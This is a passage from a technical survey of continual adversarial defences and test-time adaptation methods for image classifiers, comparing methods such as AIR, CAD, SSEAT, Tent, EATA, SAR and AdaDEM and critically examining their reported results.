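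Feature extraction, a much simpler baseline, does about as well as AIR when the hardest condition comes first. It normally keeps a network's trained features fixed and retrains only the final layer. After training on PGD, FGSM and clean images in turn, it had 44.42%, 53.63% and 73.77% accuracy on the three, while AIR had 42.35%, 52.44% and 76.66%. Features that withstand PGD evidently need little change to handle the easier conditions. AIR also works in the opposite order, but feature extraction fails there, with a model trained first on clean images reaching only 30.90% under PGD.

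In the ablation, which tests the method with parts removed, the noisy copies and the blends each improved accuracy under the earlier attack, and the regulariser improved it under both attacks. Zhou and Hua also warn that AIR's performance can fluctuate, and suggest monitoring training to pick a better model. This would be hard for a defender without the old attacks, since measuring what the model has retained requires running them.

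### Why invented changes might preserve an old defence

Zhou and Hua reason that every attacked image lies close to its clean original, so if the new model matches the old one everywhere near the clean images, the two should also match on images altered by the old attack.

However, random noise samples the neighbourhood very sparsely. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random change of L2 size 0.5 typically moves it only about $0.5/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.009$ along any given direction, while an attack can move it the full 0.5 in the direction that harms the model most. Two models can therefore agree on nearly all noisy copies and still differ along that direction. AIR probably works because its copies start from attacked images and because the new attack in the experiments is so similar to the old one. FGSM and PGD search within the same L∞ budget, which also contains the clean images.

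A sequence such as L2 followed by StAdv would be a much harder test. The L2-trained model described earlier had about 2% accuracy under StAdv, so as a teacher it would misclassify nearly all StAdv images. Noise and cropping might undo some of the damage, but where they didn't, distillation would pull the new model towards wrong answers while the adversarial training loss pulled it towards the right ones. In a later paper on the DDeR method, Wang and colleagues also suspect that AIR may fail when attacks differ greatly, but they don't test this. Zhou and Hua (2024), in *Supplementary Material for “Defense without Forgetting”*, add sequences with the optimisation-based CW attack, but use them to measure forgetting in plain adversarial training.

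The test attacks are also fairly weak. Zhou and Hua leave out AutoAttack because researchers normally use it for evaluation rather than training, but they could still have used it as a final test. This would have been valuable because training a model to give the same output on noisy copies of an input can cause gradient masking.

### Learning from ten examples per class

AIR still needs a full labelled training set altered by the new attack. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (CAD), in its August 2025 version, starts from a few captured examples. It requires a defence to adapt to new attacks without forgetting old ones, learn from few examples, use little memory, and classify both clean and attacked images accurately. Web crawlers, security staff or users might supply the examples, which come with correct labels. The experiments use ten examples per class for each new attack, or 100 images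 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

CAD leaves the original classifier, called the target model, unchanged. It adds a defence model trained on attacked images and a small network called the weight estimator. An incoming image passes through all three. The estimator judges whether the image looks clean or attacked and outputs two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, which determine how much each classifier contributes to the final scores:

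$$\text{logits}(x) = w_1 f_{\text{target}}(x) + w_2 f_{\text{defence}}(x) .$$

The estimator and the first defence model are trained before any new attack appears. The defence model learns from PGD images made against the target model, and its training reserves room for later attacks. For CIFAR-10 and eight expected attacks, CAD adds 80 empty "virtual" classes to the final layer. It then trains with four cross-entropy terms:

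$$\begin{aligned} L_0 = {} & \mathrm{CE}(f(x), y) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(\mathrm{mask}(f(x), y), \hat{y}) \\ & + \mathrm{CE}(f(z), \hat{y}) + \gamma\, \mathrm{CE}(\mathrm{mask}(f(z), \hat{y}), \hat{\hat{y}}) . \end{aligned}$$

The first term trains the model to assign attacked image $x$ to its correct class $y$. The second removes the correct class's score and makes the nearest virtual class $\hat{y}$ the runner-up. CAD describes this term as pushing the image away from the virtual classes, but minimising it does the opposite. In the third and fourth terms, $z$ is a blend of two images from different classes, made inside the network. The third term trains the model to assign $z$ to a virtual class, and the fourth makes the nearest real class $\hat{\hat{y}}$ the runner-up. With $\gamma = 0.01$, the runner-up terms have little weight. The images of each real class end up closer together, which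 leaves space between classes for later attacks.

When a new attack arrives, CAD updates the defence model in four steps:

1. It discards any captured images that the defence model already classifies correctly.
2. It gives the rest new class numbers, $y + N \times i$ for class $y$ of $N$ at stage $i$. On CIFAR-10, class 3 becomes class 23 under the second new attack. The remainder after division by 10 recovers the original class.
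3. It freezes the feature extractor, which is the network without its final layer, and trains the new part of that layer for four epochs. Stored averages from earlier attacks supply the replay.
4. It averages the features of the captured images in each class and stores the result, called a prototype.

Prototypes take up little space. The CIFAR-10 network summarises each image in 640 numbers, so 90 prototypes for ten classes and nine attacks contain about as many numbers as 19 images. The update loss is $L_{\text{ce}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{proto}}$, where $L_{\text{proto}}$ is the cross-entropy on prototypes.

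### Nine stages of attacks

The CIFAR-10 experiment mixes attacks with different kinds of budget. The table gives average accuracy (%) over all attacks seen so far. The best competing method combines OrCo and ADBS, two techniques for learning new classes from few examples. The unlimited version of CAD uses abundant data to train a separate defence model for each attack.

| Latest attack | CAD | OrCo with ADBS | CAD, unlimited |
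|---|---|---|---|
| SNIM | 89.1 | 87.2 | 95.5 |
| VNIM | 90.5 | 86.6 | 95.1 |
| CW | 84.1 | 82.3 | 95.2 |
| DeepFool | 84.8 | 81.8 | 94.9 |
| EAD | 81.1 | 80.3 | 95.3 |
| EADEN | 82.1 | 79.5 | 94.6 |
| OnePixel | 82.8 | 79.0 | 96.0 |
| SparseFool | 78.2 | 75.3 | 95.2 |

After the initial PGD training, CAD's accuracy was 94.5%. By the last stage, it was 17 points below the version with no limits on data or memory, so those limits lowered its accuracy by roughly that much. EWC, a classic weight-penalty method, ended at 22.2%.

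In an ablation with four attacks, removing the reserved space lowered average accuracy at the end from 85.3% to 71.8%, while removing the prototypes lowered it to 78.5%. This indicates that overfitting to a few examples reduced accuracy more than forgetting did in this test.

On ImageNet-100, CAD had between 81.9% and 83.7% accuracy against nine L∞ attacks, and 88.1% on clean images. The undefended model had 89.8% on clean images and close to 0% under attack. LoRID, which tries to remove the attack from an image before classifying it, had 74.8% to 78.3% under attack and 74.0% on clean images. CAD's scores seem to be its accuracy on each attack just after adapting to it, so they don't show how much accuracy it later lost on earlier attacks.

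### What the attacker can see

CAD assumes a "gray-box" attacker who knows the target model's architecture and training data but doesn't know about the defence. In the formulas, each attack takes the target model as input, so both the captured examples and the test images come from attacks on the unprotected classifier, which never changes. The attacker cannot compute gradients through the defence model, discover how the system has been updated, or search for a new input change that fools it.

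An informed attacker would probably start with the weight estimator. In the ablation, removing it left accuracy under attack at 85.3% but cut clean accuracy from 95.8% to 55.9%. This suggests that the defence model handles almost all attacked images and the target model almost all clean ones. An attacker who knew this could look for a change that fools the target model and appears clean to the estimator, a four-layer network trained only once. CAD's main experiments don't include this attack, so they provide little evidence of how secure the defence is once its design is known.

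CAD criticises AIR for low accuracy on both clean and attacked images and questions whether its setting is reasonable. The criticism of clean accuracy is fair, since AIR had about 77% on CIFAR-10 after the longer sequences, compared with 95.8% for CAD. But comparing their accuracy under attack is unfair, because AIR faces an attacker who can see the updated model and compute a new attack against it. CAD's main tables also don't include AIR. A fair test would attack each complete system with full knowledge of it, then test both on fixed images made against a separate classifier.

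The adversarial training baselines in CAD's tables have a similar problem. They were tested on attacks transferred from another model, which are easier to resist than attacks aimed at the model itself. But CAD had trained on attacks against the same classifier used to make the test images, so some of its lead may reflect this closer match between training and test.

CAD also reports that its protection against unseen attacks levels off. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under four unseen attacks was 71.9% after PGD training, 77.0% after four more attacks, and 88.7% after 30 simulated ones. Ten more simulated attacks did not improve it. CAD suggests that a defence trained on enough attacks might no longer need to adapt. But the four unseen attacks all stay within the same L∞ budget, so none of them is new by CAR's definition.

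### Keeping a small stock of old examples

A defender with some storage can keep actual attacked images. *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proposes SSEAT, which uses 1,000 labelled images per attack and keeps 1,000 for replay. To choose them, it alters several copies of each image, for example by changing the colours or cutting out a patch, and counts how many the model assigns to the same class. If eight of ten match, the image's uncertainty is 0.2. SSEAT sorts the images by uncertainty and picks them at regular intervals, so the stored set ranges from easy to difficult. On replayed images, it also penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs.

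On CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy after five attacks from 60.52% to 81.92%, and accuracy under PGD from 72.49% to 78.35%. In a separate ablation, replay alone beat distillation alone on clean images and under every attack, and using both worked best.

These scores come from black-box tests, in which the attacker has no access to the defended model, and they are hard to interpret. Accuracy under 20-step PGD was 78.4% with a budget of 8/255 and 76.7% with four times that budget. The models were probably retrained for each budget, since their clean accuracy also changed, but such a small drop suggests that the test images were not very effective against the defended model. The FGSM scores for 1,000 training images per stage are also inconsistent, at 74.86% in the main results and 92.79% in a test of different training sizes.

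DDeR, which Wang and colleagues published the following year, stores summaries of images instead. It keeps the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the features for each past attack and draws artificial features from them:

$$f_k = \mu_k + L_k z, \qquad \Sigma_k = L_k L_k^T, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I) .$$

DDeR adds small modules called experts to a frozen pretrained network. Each attack has its own router, a layer that selects which experts to use, and a separate selector network chooses the router for each image. The artificial features train the selector to recognise images from earlier attacks. In an ImageNet ablation with five attacks, training it with these features raised accuracy under FGSM from 63.91% to 68.56%. DDeR trains 58,000 parameters and had a peak memory use of 19.4 GB, compared with 83 million parameters and 32.5 GB for SSEAT in the same tests.

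For a sequence of L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, DDeR reports 38.21% union accuracy and SSEAT 36.94%. These figures are probably too high. For all seven methods compared, union accuracy exactly equals accuracy under L1, the hardest attack. This would require that, for every method, every image classified correctly under L1 is also classified correctly under the other two attacks. More likely, the reported "union" is the lowest of the three accuracies, which is only an upper bound on the true union accuracy.

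### When new classes arrive instead of new attacks

*Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (Mi, Tang and colleagues, ICCV 2025) studies a similar-sounding problem in which the attack stays the same but the model learns new classes over time. On CIFAR-10, the model learns two classes at each of five stages and must recognise all ten under attack at the end. It keeps only a small set of images from earlier classes.

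Adversarial training makes forgetting worse here. With 200 stored images, replay alone gave 48.80% clean accuracy and 0.27% under PGD. Adding adversarial training lowered clean accuracy to 28.18% and raised accuracy under PGD to 17.86%. Mi and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the cross-entropy gradient. For any wrong class, the gradient with respect to its logit equals the probability the model gives that class. Suppose the model gives a truck image a 5% probability of being a bird, a class learned earlier, and an attack raises this to 40%. Training then pushes the bird logit down eight times as hard. With few bird images left to counteract this, the model soon stops predicting birds.

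Their remedy adjusts the logits during training so that new images push old classes down less and stored images push new classes down more. They also store only images that resist attack well, meaning those the model misclassifies at fewer than five steps of ten-step PGD. Images misclassified more often lie near the boundary between classes, and Mi and colleagues argue that a small set of them represents a class poorly. Counting the steps adds almost no computation, since training runs the attack anyway.

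Choosing which images to store added little to final accuracy. For one method with 200 stored images, adjusting the logits of past and current classes raised accuracy under PGD from 15.72% to 18.58%, and selecting robust images raised it to 19.81%. Storing more images had a larger effect. For ordinary adversarial training, storing 5,120 images instead of 200 raised accuracy under PGD from 17.86% to 27.28%.

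The best examples to replay may depend on the problem. SSEAT replays images across the full range from easy to difficult. *COPA* (2026), which defends language models against malicious instructions hidden in text, more often replays the examples it handles least securely. Sampling all stored examples equally instead raised the attack success rate from 3.5% to 16.3%. This does not necessarily conflict with Mi and colleagues' preference for robust images, because they use it to choose what to store, and COPA only changes how often stored examples are replayed.

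Storing robust images doesn't solve the problem of new attacks on the same classes. In that setting, every class is present at every stage and the defender usually has all the training images, but the old attack is no longer available. An image's resistance to one fixed attack is weak evidence of how well it would preserve a defence against another. The logit adjustment might still be useful in CAD, because CAD treats each class under a new attack as a new class, but neither group has tested this.

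### Data, labels and time

The methods need very different amounts of data for an update. The table includes continual robust training for comparison, and a dash means the main paper gives no training time.

| Method | Kept from earlier stages | Labelled data for an update | Training per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual robust training | Attack code and training images | Full training set | 10 epochs; about 2.3 hours on CIFAR-10 with sampling |
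| AIR | Previous model | Full training set under the new attack | — |
| CAD | One prototype per class and attack | 10 images per class | 4 epochs, final layer only |
| SSEAT | 1,000 images and the previous model | 1,000 images | 20 epochs |
| DDeR | Feature statistics, routers and some old weights | Training set under the new attack | 30 epochs, plus 20 for the router picker |
| Mi and colleagues | 200 to 5,120 images | All images of the new classes | — |

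Epochs aren't comparable between rows, since four passes through 100 images take far less time than ten through 50,000. CAD's update is probably by far the fastest, but the defender must first find and label the examples, and none of these experiments measure how long that takes. In their 2026 work on scarce data, Wang and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming plentiful examples of each attack. A defender with only a few examples will probably have to accept a narrow patch like CAD's at first, then reconstruct the attack and retrain properly.

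## Adapting without labels by normalisation statistics and entropy minimisation

When foggy images start arriving after a classifier's release, there are usually no labelled examples for adapting it, not even the ten per class that CAD needs. Each incoming batch still provides the mean and variance of the classifier's channel activations and the confidence of its predictions. The simplest form of test-time adaptation uses only the mean and variance, and most of the better-known methods also use prediction confidence.

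### Recomputing the normalisation statistics

In the earlier fog example, a channel's stored mean and standard deviation were 4 and 2, but in fog they were 6 and 1. Suppose the channel has a value of 5 in a foggy image, one standard deviation below the foggy mean. Normalising with the stored statistics gives $(5-4)/2 = 0.5$, so the later layers receive an above-average value. Normalising with the foggy batch's own statistics gives $(5-6)/1 = -1$, the same result that an equally low value of 2 would give on a clear photograph.

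*Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) proposes correcting for changed inputs by recomputing the mean and variance of every channel on each test batch, instead of using the values saved from training. The method, now often called BN-adapt, leaves the trained weights unchanged, takes little compute and needs no gradients. It also keeps nothing from one batch to the next, so an unusual batch can't harm later predictions.

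Although BN-adapt is a small change, it cut average error on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5 from 40.8% to 17.3% in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020). But BN-adapt corrects only the centre and spread of each channel, so if noise makes an edge-detecting channel respond to grain, rescaling the channel doesn't restore the edges.

### Batches that give misleading statistics

BN-adapt assumes the batch is a fair sample of current conditions. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe three situations where it isn't: the batch is small, it mixes several corruptions, or a few classes dominate it.

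Normalising with a batch's own statistics can erase class information when the batch is imbalanced. Suppose a channel averages 6 on vehicles and 2 on animals, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A batch with equal numbers of both has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of about 2.24, so a typical vehicle gets a normalised value of 0.89 and a typical animal −0.89. A batch from a motorway camera might contain only vehicles. Its mean would then be 6, so a typical vehicle would get 0 and the channel would no longer indicate to later layers that the image shows a vehicle.

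Mixed corruptions cause a similar problem because the shared mean fits none of them. Estimates from small batches are also noisy. If the channel means of individual images have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 64 images is typically off by 0.125 and the mean of four by 0.5.

Niu and colleagues recommend networks with group or layer normalisation, which compute statistics for each image independently of the rest of the batch. These networks have no stored averages for BN-adapt to replace, so any adaptation has to come from changing weights.

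### Entropy as a training loss

Tent changes a few weights as well. Its loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k ,$$

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all $C$ classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues chose it because, on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, confident predictions are right more often and harsher corruption raises entropy. For each batch, Tent does the following:

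1. It runs the images through the network, using the batch's own means and variances, and outputs its predictions.
2. It computes the average entropy of those predictions and its gradient with respect to the scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ of every normalised channel.
3. It takes one step that lowers the entropy, leaving all other weights frozen.
4. It uses the new scales and shifts for the next batch.

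The current batch does not benefit from its own gradient update. The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues found that updating all the weights never improved on the unadapted model, while updating only the last layer could improve accuracy at first but then reduced it.

### Deriving the gradient

Since $\log p_k = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$, the entropy can be written in terms of the logits as

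$$H = \log \sum_j e^{z_j} - \sum_k p_k z_k .$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$. For the second, the softmax gives $\partial p_k / \partial z_i = p_k(\delta_{ik} - p_i)$, where $\delta_{ik}$ is 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise. Together,

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_i} = p_i - p_i - p_i\Big(z_i - \sum_k p_k z_k\Big) = -p_i\,(\log p_i + H) .$$

The last step holds because $z_i$ minus the average logit $\sum_k p_k z_k$ equals $\log p_i + H$. Lowering the entropy means moving each logit $z_i$ in the direction $p_i(\log p_i + H)$.

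For an image with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.898.

| Class | Probability | $\log p_i + H$ | Direction of the logit | Probability after a step of size 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.387 | +0.232 | 0.677 |
| Second | 0.3 | −0.306 | −0.092 | 0.245 |
| Third | 0.1 | −1.405 | −0.140 | 0.078 |

The step lowers the entropy to about 0.807 without using the correct label. The cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.39 if the first class is correct, but rises from 1.20 to 1.41 if the second is, because the model has become more confident in a wrong prediction.

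A class's logit rises whenever its probability exceeds $e^{-H}$, which is 0.41 in this example. The logits of two leading classes can therefore rise together, as they would with probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The gradient approaches zero as the prediction becomes uniform or certain.

Tent, however, changes the logits only through scales and shifts that all the images share, so each update is a compromise across the batch. If most of the confident predictions in the batch are right, adjustments that make them more certain may also correct some of the wrong ones. Wang and colleagues found that the learned adjustments carry over to new images. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent had 34.2% error on the test images after adapting to a separate, larger set with the same corruption, compared with 37.3% after adapting to the test images themselves. The link between confidence and accuracy is loose, though.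 Across 75 combinations of corruption and severity, the change in entropy had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in cross-entropy.

Sharing weights also doesn't prevent entropy minimisation from reaching a useless solution, because a model that assigns every image to the same class with complete certainty has zero average entropy, the lowest possible value.

In the original experiments, Tent reduced average ImageNet-C error across all five severities to 44.0%, compared with 49.9% for recomputed statistics. It did not help on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, two test sets that researchers built by repeating the original collection procedures. Models make more errors on both than on the original test sets. When a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3% to 79.8%.

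### Choosing which images to learn from

In Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, the first fault to repair is Tent's use of every image, however uncertain the prediction. They found that images with very high entropy could make adaptation worse. Their method, ETA, drops any image with entropy above a threshold $E_0$ and gives the rest a weight of

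$$S_{\text{ent}}(x) = e^{\,E_0 - H(x)}, \qquad E_0 = 0.4 \log C .$$

The threshold is about 0.92 for ten classes and 2.76 for 1,000. With three classes it would be 0.44, so ETA would ignore the image in the worked example. The weights favour images the classifier is confident about, by up to 2.5 times for ten classes and nearly 16 times for 1,000.

A second filter removes redundant images. ETA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's output probabilities, giving each new batch 10% of the weight. It learns from an image only if the cosine similarity between its output and $m$ is below 0.4 on CIFAR-10 or 0.05 on ImageNet. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

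On ImageNet-C with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter and its weights cut error from 71.6% to 65.7%, and the redundancy filter cut it further to 65.0%. The number of images used for learning fell from 50,000 to 26,694 and then to 19,121. Nearly all the accuracy gain came from ignoring uncertain images, while the redundancy filter mainly saved computation. The full method was only slightly faster than Tent, taking 102 seconds instead of 113, because every image still needs a forward pass.

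The table gives errors (%) at severity 5 for a ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network. The average covers all 15 corruptions. The methods restart from the source model for each corruption, except in the row where they reset at every batch.

| Method | Gaussian noise | Fog | Contrast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 97.8 | 75.6 | 94.6 | 82.0 |
| BN-adapt | 84.5 | 51.5 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
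| Tent, reset after every batch | 85.4 | 53.2 | 83.9 | 69.4 |
| Tent | 71.6 | 42.5 | 74.9 | 57.4 |
| ETA | 64.9 | 39.9 | 55.0 | 51.9 |
| EATA | 65.0 | 40.1 | 55.7 | 52.2 |

When Tent resets after every batch, it does slightly worse than BN-adapt, even though this version predicts again after its update. A single entropy-minimisation step apparently helps very little, and Tent's advantage comes from accumulating hundreds of them, which also lets mistakes build up.

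Even with better filtering, adaptation still needs a reasonably large batch. With one image at a time, both Tent and ETA had 0.1% accuracy on Gaussian noise, the same as random guessing among 1,000 classes. Adapting on a sliding window of the latest 64 images raised this to 29.5% for Tent and 32.4% for ETA. When all 15 corruptions arrived in random order at severity 5, the unadapted model had 18.0% accuracy, Tent 2.3% and EATA 26.6%.

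### Protecting the weights that matter on clean images

EATA adds to ETA a penalty against forgetting how to classify ordinary images:

$$L = S(x)\,H(x) + \beta_F \sum_i \omega_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^S)^2 .$$

Here $S(x)$ combines the two filters, $\theta_i$ is one of the scales or shifts, and $\theta_i^S$ is its value in the source model. The importance $\omega_i$ comes from the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on each weight. To compute it, EATA runs the source model on clean images before adaptation starts, treats its predictions as correct, and averages the squared gradient of the cross-entropy for each weight. If two weights with importances of 5 and 0.1 both move by 0.1, the first adds 0.05 to the sum and the second adds 0.001. The strength $\beta_F$ is 1 on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet.

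EATA and ETA have almost the same error on corrupted images, so the penalty has little effect on that error. Niu and colleagues also ran the 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting the model. After the first three corruptions, Tent's accuracy on both clean and corrupted images fell rapidly towards zero, while EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to that of the original model.

The penalty requires clean images, which a defender without training data may not have. Niu and colleagues suggest picking them out of the incoming stream with a detector for unusual inputs, and find that 300 are enough. But *RDumb* (2023) points out that the official code uses clean ImageNet validation images, which the method shouldn't have access to. ImageNet-C consists of corrupted copies of those same images. The survey by Maharana and colleagues also lists EATA among the methods that use a small amount of source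 data. Access to clean images doesn't explain EATA's advantage over Tent on corrupted images, since ETA does as well without the penalty. But EATA's results on forgetting depend on data that a strict test would withhold.

### Large gradients and flat minima

An entropy filter can still admit images whose updates damage the model. In the 2023 work, Niu and colleagues tracked the gradients of a ResNet-50 with group normalisation as it adapted to Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the size of the gradients stayed stable. At severity 5, it suddenly increased, then fell almost to zero as the model began to assign every image to the same class, which is known as model collapse. The model doesn't recover because, once it is almost certain about every image, the gradient term $p_i(\log p_i + H)$ is close to zero for every class, so entropy minimisation barely changes the model.

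Ideally, SAR would drop the images with the largest gradients, but typical gradient sizes differ between networks and corruptions, so no single threshold works for all of them. SAR instead filters by entropy, as EATA does, because many of the large gradients come from high-entropy images and entropy always lies between 0 and $\log C$ for $C$ classes.

Some confident images also have large gradients. To limit their effect, SAR looks for weights at which the entropy stays low even if the weights move a little:

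$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le \rho} H(x; \theta + \epsilon) .$$

Suppose two solutions have the same entropy but curvatures of 100 and 1. An update of 0.1 raises the entropy by $\tfrac12 \times 100 \times 0.1^2 = 0.5$ at the sharp solution and by only 0.005 at the flat one. SAR approximates the inner search with a single step uphill, $\hat\epsilon = \rho\, \nabla H / \|\nabla H\|_2$, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the weights from before the step. This takes a second pass through the network for the images that remain after filtering. As a last resort, SAR resets the adapted weights to their source values if the running average of the entropy falls too low.

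SAR acts on the model's outputs and weights, and its extension, SAR², also uses the features. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the features became highly correlated with one another as soon as a model collapsed. Before that, the prediction for an average feature vector grew more biased towards particular classes. SAR² keeps a running average of the features for each predicted class and penalises both changes. In a continuous run with imbalanced classes, it raised the accuracy of the group-normalised ResNet-50 by 21.9 points over SAR, so filtering and flat minima alone evidently left much of the problem unsolved.

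### Splitting entropy into two parts

Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace two further faults to the entropy formula itself. They split it into the terms used in the derivation above:

$$H = \underbrace{-\sum_k p_k z_k}_{T} + \underbrace{\log \sum_j e^{z_j}}_{Q} .$$

Lowering $T$ moves each logit by $p_i(T + z_i + 1)$, which strongly favours the leading class, while lowering $Q$ moves each logit by $-p_i$, which holds that class back. These changes nearly cancel when the model is almost certain, so the most reliable images contribute least to learning. Ma and colleagues call this reward collapse. The second fault, easy-class bias, is that the model assigns too many images to classes that are already easy for it. On an ImageNet-C test with equal numbers of images from each class, Tent's predictions became heavily unbalanced.

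They first added two settings: a temperature $\tau$ that softens the probabilities in $T$, and a weight $\alpha$ on $Q$. The version called DEM* chooses both using labels for about 20% of the test data, so it shows what tuning could achieve rather than what a deployed model could do. AdaDEM needs no labels or tuning. Its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{\delta} \sum_i (p_i - \bar p_{k,i})\, z_i ,$$

where $k$ is the predicted class and $\bar p_k$ is a running average of the probabilities for images assigned to that class. The divisor $\delta$ is the total size of the push from $T$ over all logits, which prevents uncertain images from dominating.

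For the earlier image with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the push from $T$ is 0.832, 0.208 and −0.040. Suppose the first class is easy, and images assigned to it have average probabilities of 0.9, 0.07 and 0.03. Subtracting these gives −0.068, 0.138 and −0.070. Ordinary entropy minimisation would raise the first logit, but AdaDEM lowers it and raises the second, because 60% is unusually low confidence for the first class. This can correct a bias, but it can also undo a correct, low-confidence prediction.

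The table gives accuracy (%) on ImageNet-C for separate corruptions and for a continual stream. ViT-B/16 is a transformer network with layer normalisation.

| Method | ResNet-50, separate | ResNet-50, continual | ViT-B/16, separate | ViT-B/16, continual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 31.5 | 31.5 | 38.8 | 38.8 |
| Tent | 40.0 | 31.2 | 53.1 | 58.6 |
| DEM*, tuned with labels | 41.8 | 39.0 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
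| AdaDEM | 44.8 | 37.7 | 61.5 | 63.2 |

AdaDEM improves on Tent in every column. It outperforms DEM* on separate corruptions, but DEM* is slightly better in both continual streams, contrary to Ma and colleagues' claim that AdaDEM outperforms it. On the transformer, replacing the entropy loss in SAR and EATA with AdaDEM's loss raised accuracy on separate corruptions from 54.2% to 65.7% for SAR and from 62.2% to 65.3% for EATA. These gains suggest that filtering images and changing the loss fix partly different problems.

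### When adaptation helps, harms or does nothing

Averages over a whole benchmark can hide conditions in which it is best not to adapt the model. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested three methods on each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. They started from a fresh copy of the source model each time and used batches of 200 images. The table gives the source model's average accuracy (%) and the percentage points that each method added to it.

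| Severity | Accuracy without adaptation | Gain with Tent | Gain with EATA | Gain with BN-adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.90 | 3.97 | 3.51 | 3.47 |
| 2 | 81.34 | 7.78 | 7.05 | 6.99 |
| 3 | 74.92 | 12.63 | 11.63 | 11.58 |
| 4 | 67.64 | 17.15 | 15.84 | 15.74 |
| 5 | 56.49 | 24.93 | 23.20 | 23.07 |

Tent raised accuracy by 13.29 points on average and BN-adapt by 12.17, so most of the gain comes from recomputing the statistics. The gains were largest for noise, at 26 to 28 points, and smallest for weather, at about 5. Under the hardest condition, impulse noise at severity 5, accuracy rose from 27.08% to 63.73% with BN-adapt and 66.96% with Tent.

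Guha Majumdar and Saha don't consider the ranking of the three methods settled, because the confidence intervals for their average gains overlap. But these intervals mainly reflect differences between corruptions, and all three methods were tested on the same images, so comparing Tent directly with BN-adapt under each condition would be a better test. Tent has the higher average at every severity.

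Adaptation lowered accuracy in six conditions for Tent and seven for each of the others. All were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, on which the source model was already at least about 90% accurate. At the lowest brightness severity, Tent lost 1.14 points and BN-adapt lost 0.79, so most of the harm came from replacing the normalisation statistics rather than from the entropy step. This is probably because the stored averages, which come from the whole training set, were still nearly right, and 200 images gave a noisier estimate.

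Batch size affects the two methods differently. Over six corruptions at severities 3 and 5, BN-adapt's accuracy rose from 82.27% with batches of 32 to 83.35% with 128 and 83.62% with 512. Tent's rose from 83.82% to 85.06%, then fell to 84.77%. Larger batches give better statistics but fewer updates: for 10,000 images, about 20 with batches of 512 instead of 313 with batches of 32. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest this tradeoff as an explanation, but they didn't vary the number of updates separately.

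EATA differed from BN-adapt by only 0.09 points on average, and they conclude that reliability filtering can make it almost inactive. The cause was probably their settings. They used a similarity threshold of 0.05 and a penalty strength of 2,000, which are the original values for ImageNet, while the values for CIFAR-10 are 0.4 and 1. If the running average $m$ gives all $C$ classes equal probability, its cosine similarity to any output $p$ is

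$$\cos(p, m) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}\,\|p\|_2} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{C}} .$$

For 1,000 classes the minimum is 0.032, so confidently classified images pass a threshold of 0.05, but for ten classes it is 0.316 and no image can pass. The real running average is only roughly balanced, but nearly every image would still fail, so the method would do little more than recompute the normalisation statistics. The result shows the risk of copying thresholds between datasets, but it is weak evidence about EATA with its intended settings.

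They also ran a stream of 256 batches at severity 5, switching between six corruptions every 32 batches without a reset. None of the three methods collapsed. Tent's accuracy on Gaussian noise rose from 74.37% to 76.37% when that corruption returned after 160 batches of others, and its accuracy on motion blur rose from 86.52% to 86.67%. BN-adapt scored the same both times, at 72.46% on Gaussian noise and 85.94% on motion blur. Since BN-adapt keeps no memory of earlier batches, this suggests that the same images came back in the same batches, so part of Tent's gain may come from having already adapted to them.

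The stream is also too short to show whether Tent is stable. In the ImageNet-C sequence on which Tent failed, each corruption lasted about 780 batches, so the first three together were roughly nine times as long as this stream. ImageNet also has a hundred times as many classes. In the survey results described earlier, Tent fell behind BN-adapt on CIFAR-10-C by the twelfth corruption, after 550 batches.

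### Asking whether a correction is worth applying

A method that could recognise the mild conditions would avoid the harm by keeping the source model's prediction. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, decide separately for each image whether to keep it. Their method, GAIN, uses statistics of earlier test images to propose a different prediction, then estimates whether the proposal is better than the source model's. It does this without updating the network or computing gradients through it.

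For each class $k$, GAIN keeps a centre for the features of images that probably belong to it, starting from the source model's own weights for that class. If $d_k$ is the squared distance from a new image to that centre, scaled by the variance of each feature, and $\pi_k$ is the estimated share of the class, the proposal is

$$\hat q_k \propto \pi_k\, e^{-d_k/2} .$$

An evaluator $\bar q$ uses the same distances but allows for uncertainty about the centres:

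$$\bar q_k \propto \pi_k\, h_k^{-D/2}\, e^{-d_k/(2h_k)}, \qquad h_k = 1 + \frac{1}{\kappa_k} .$$

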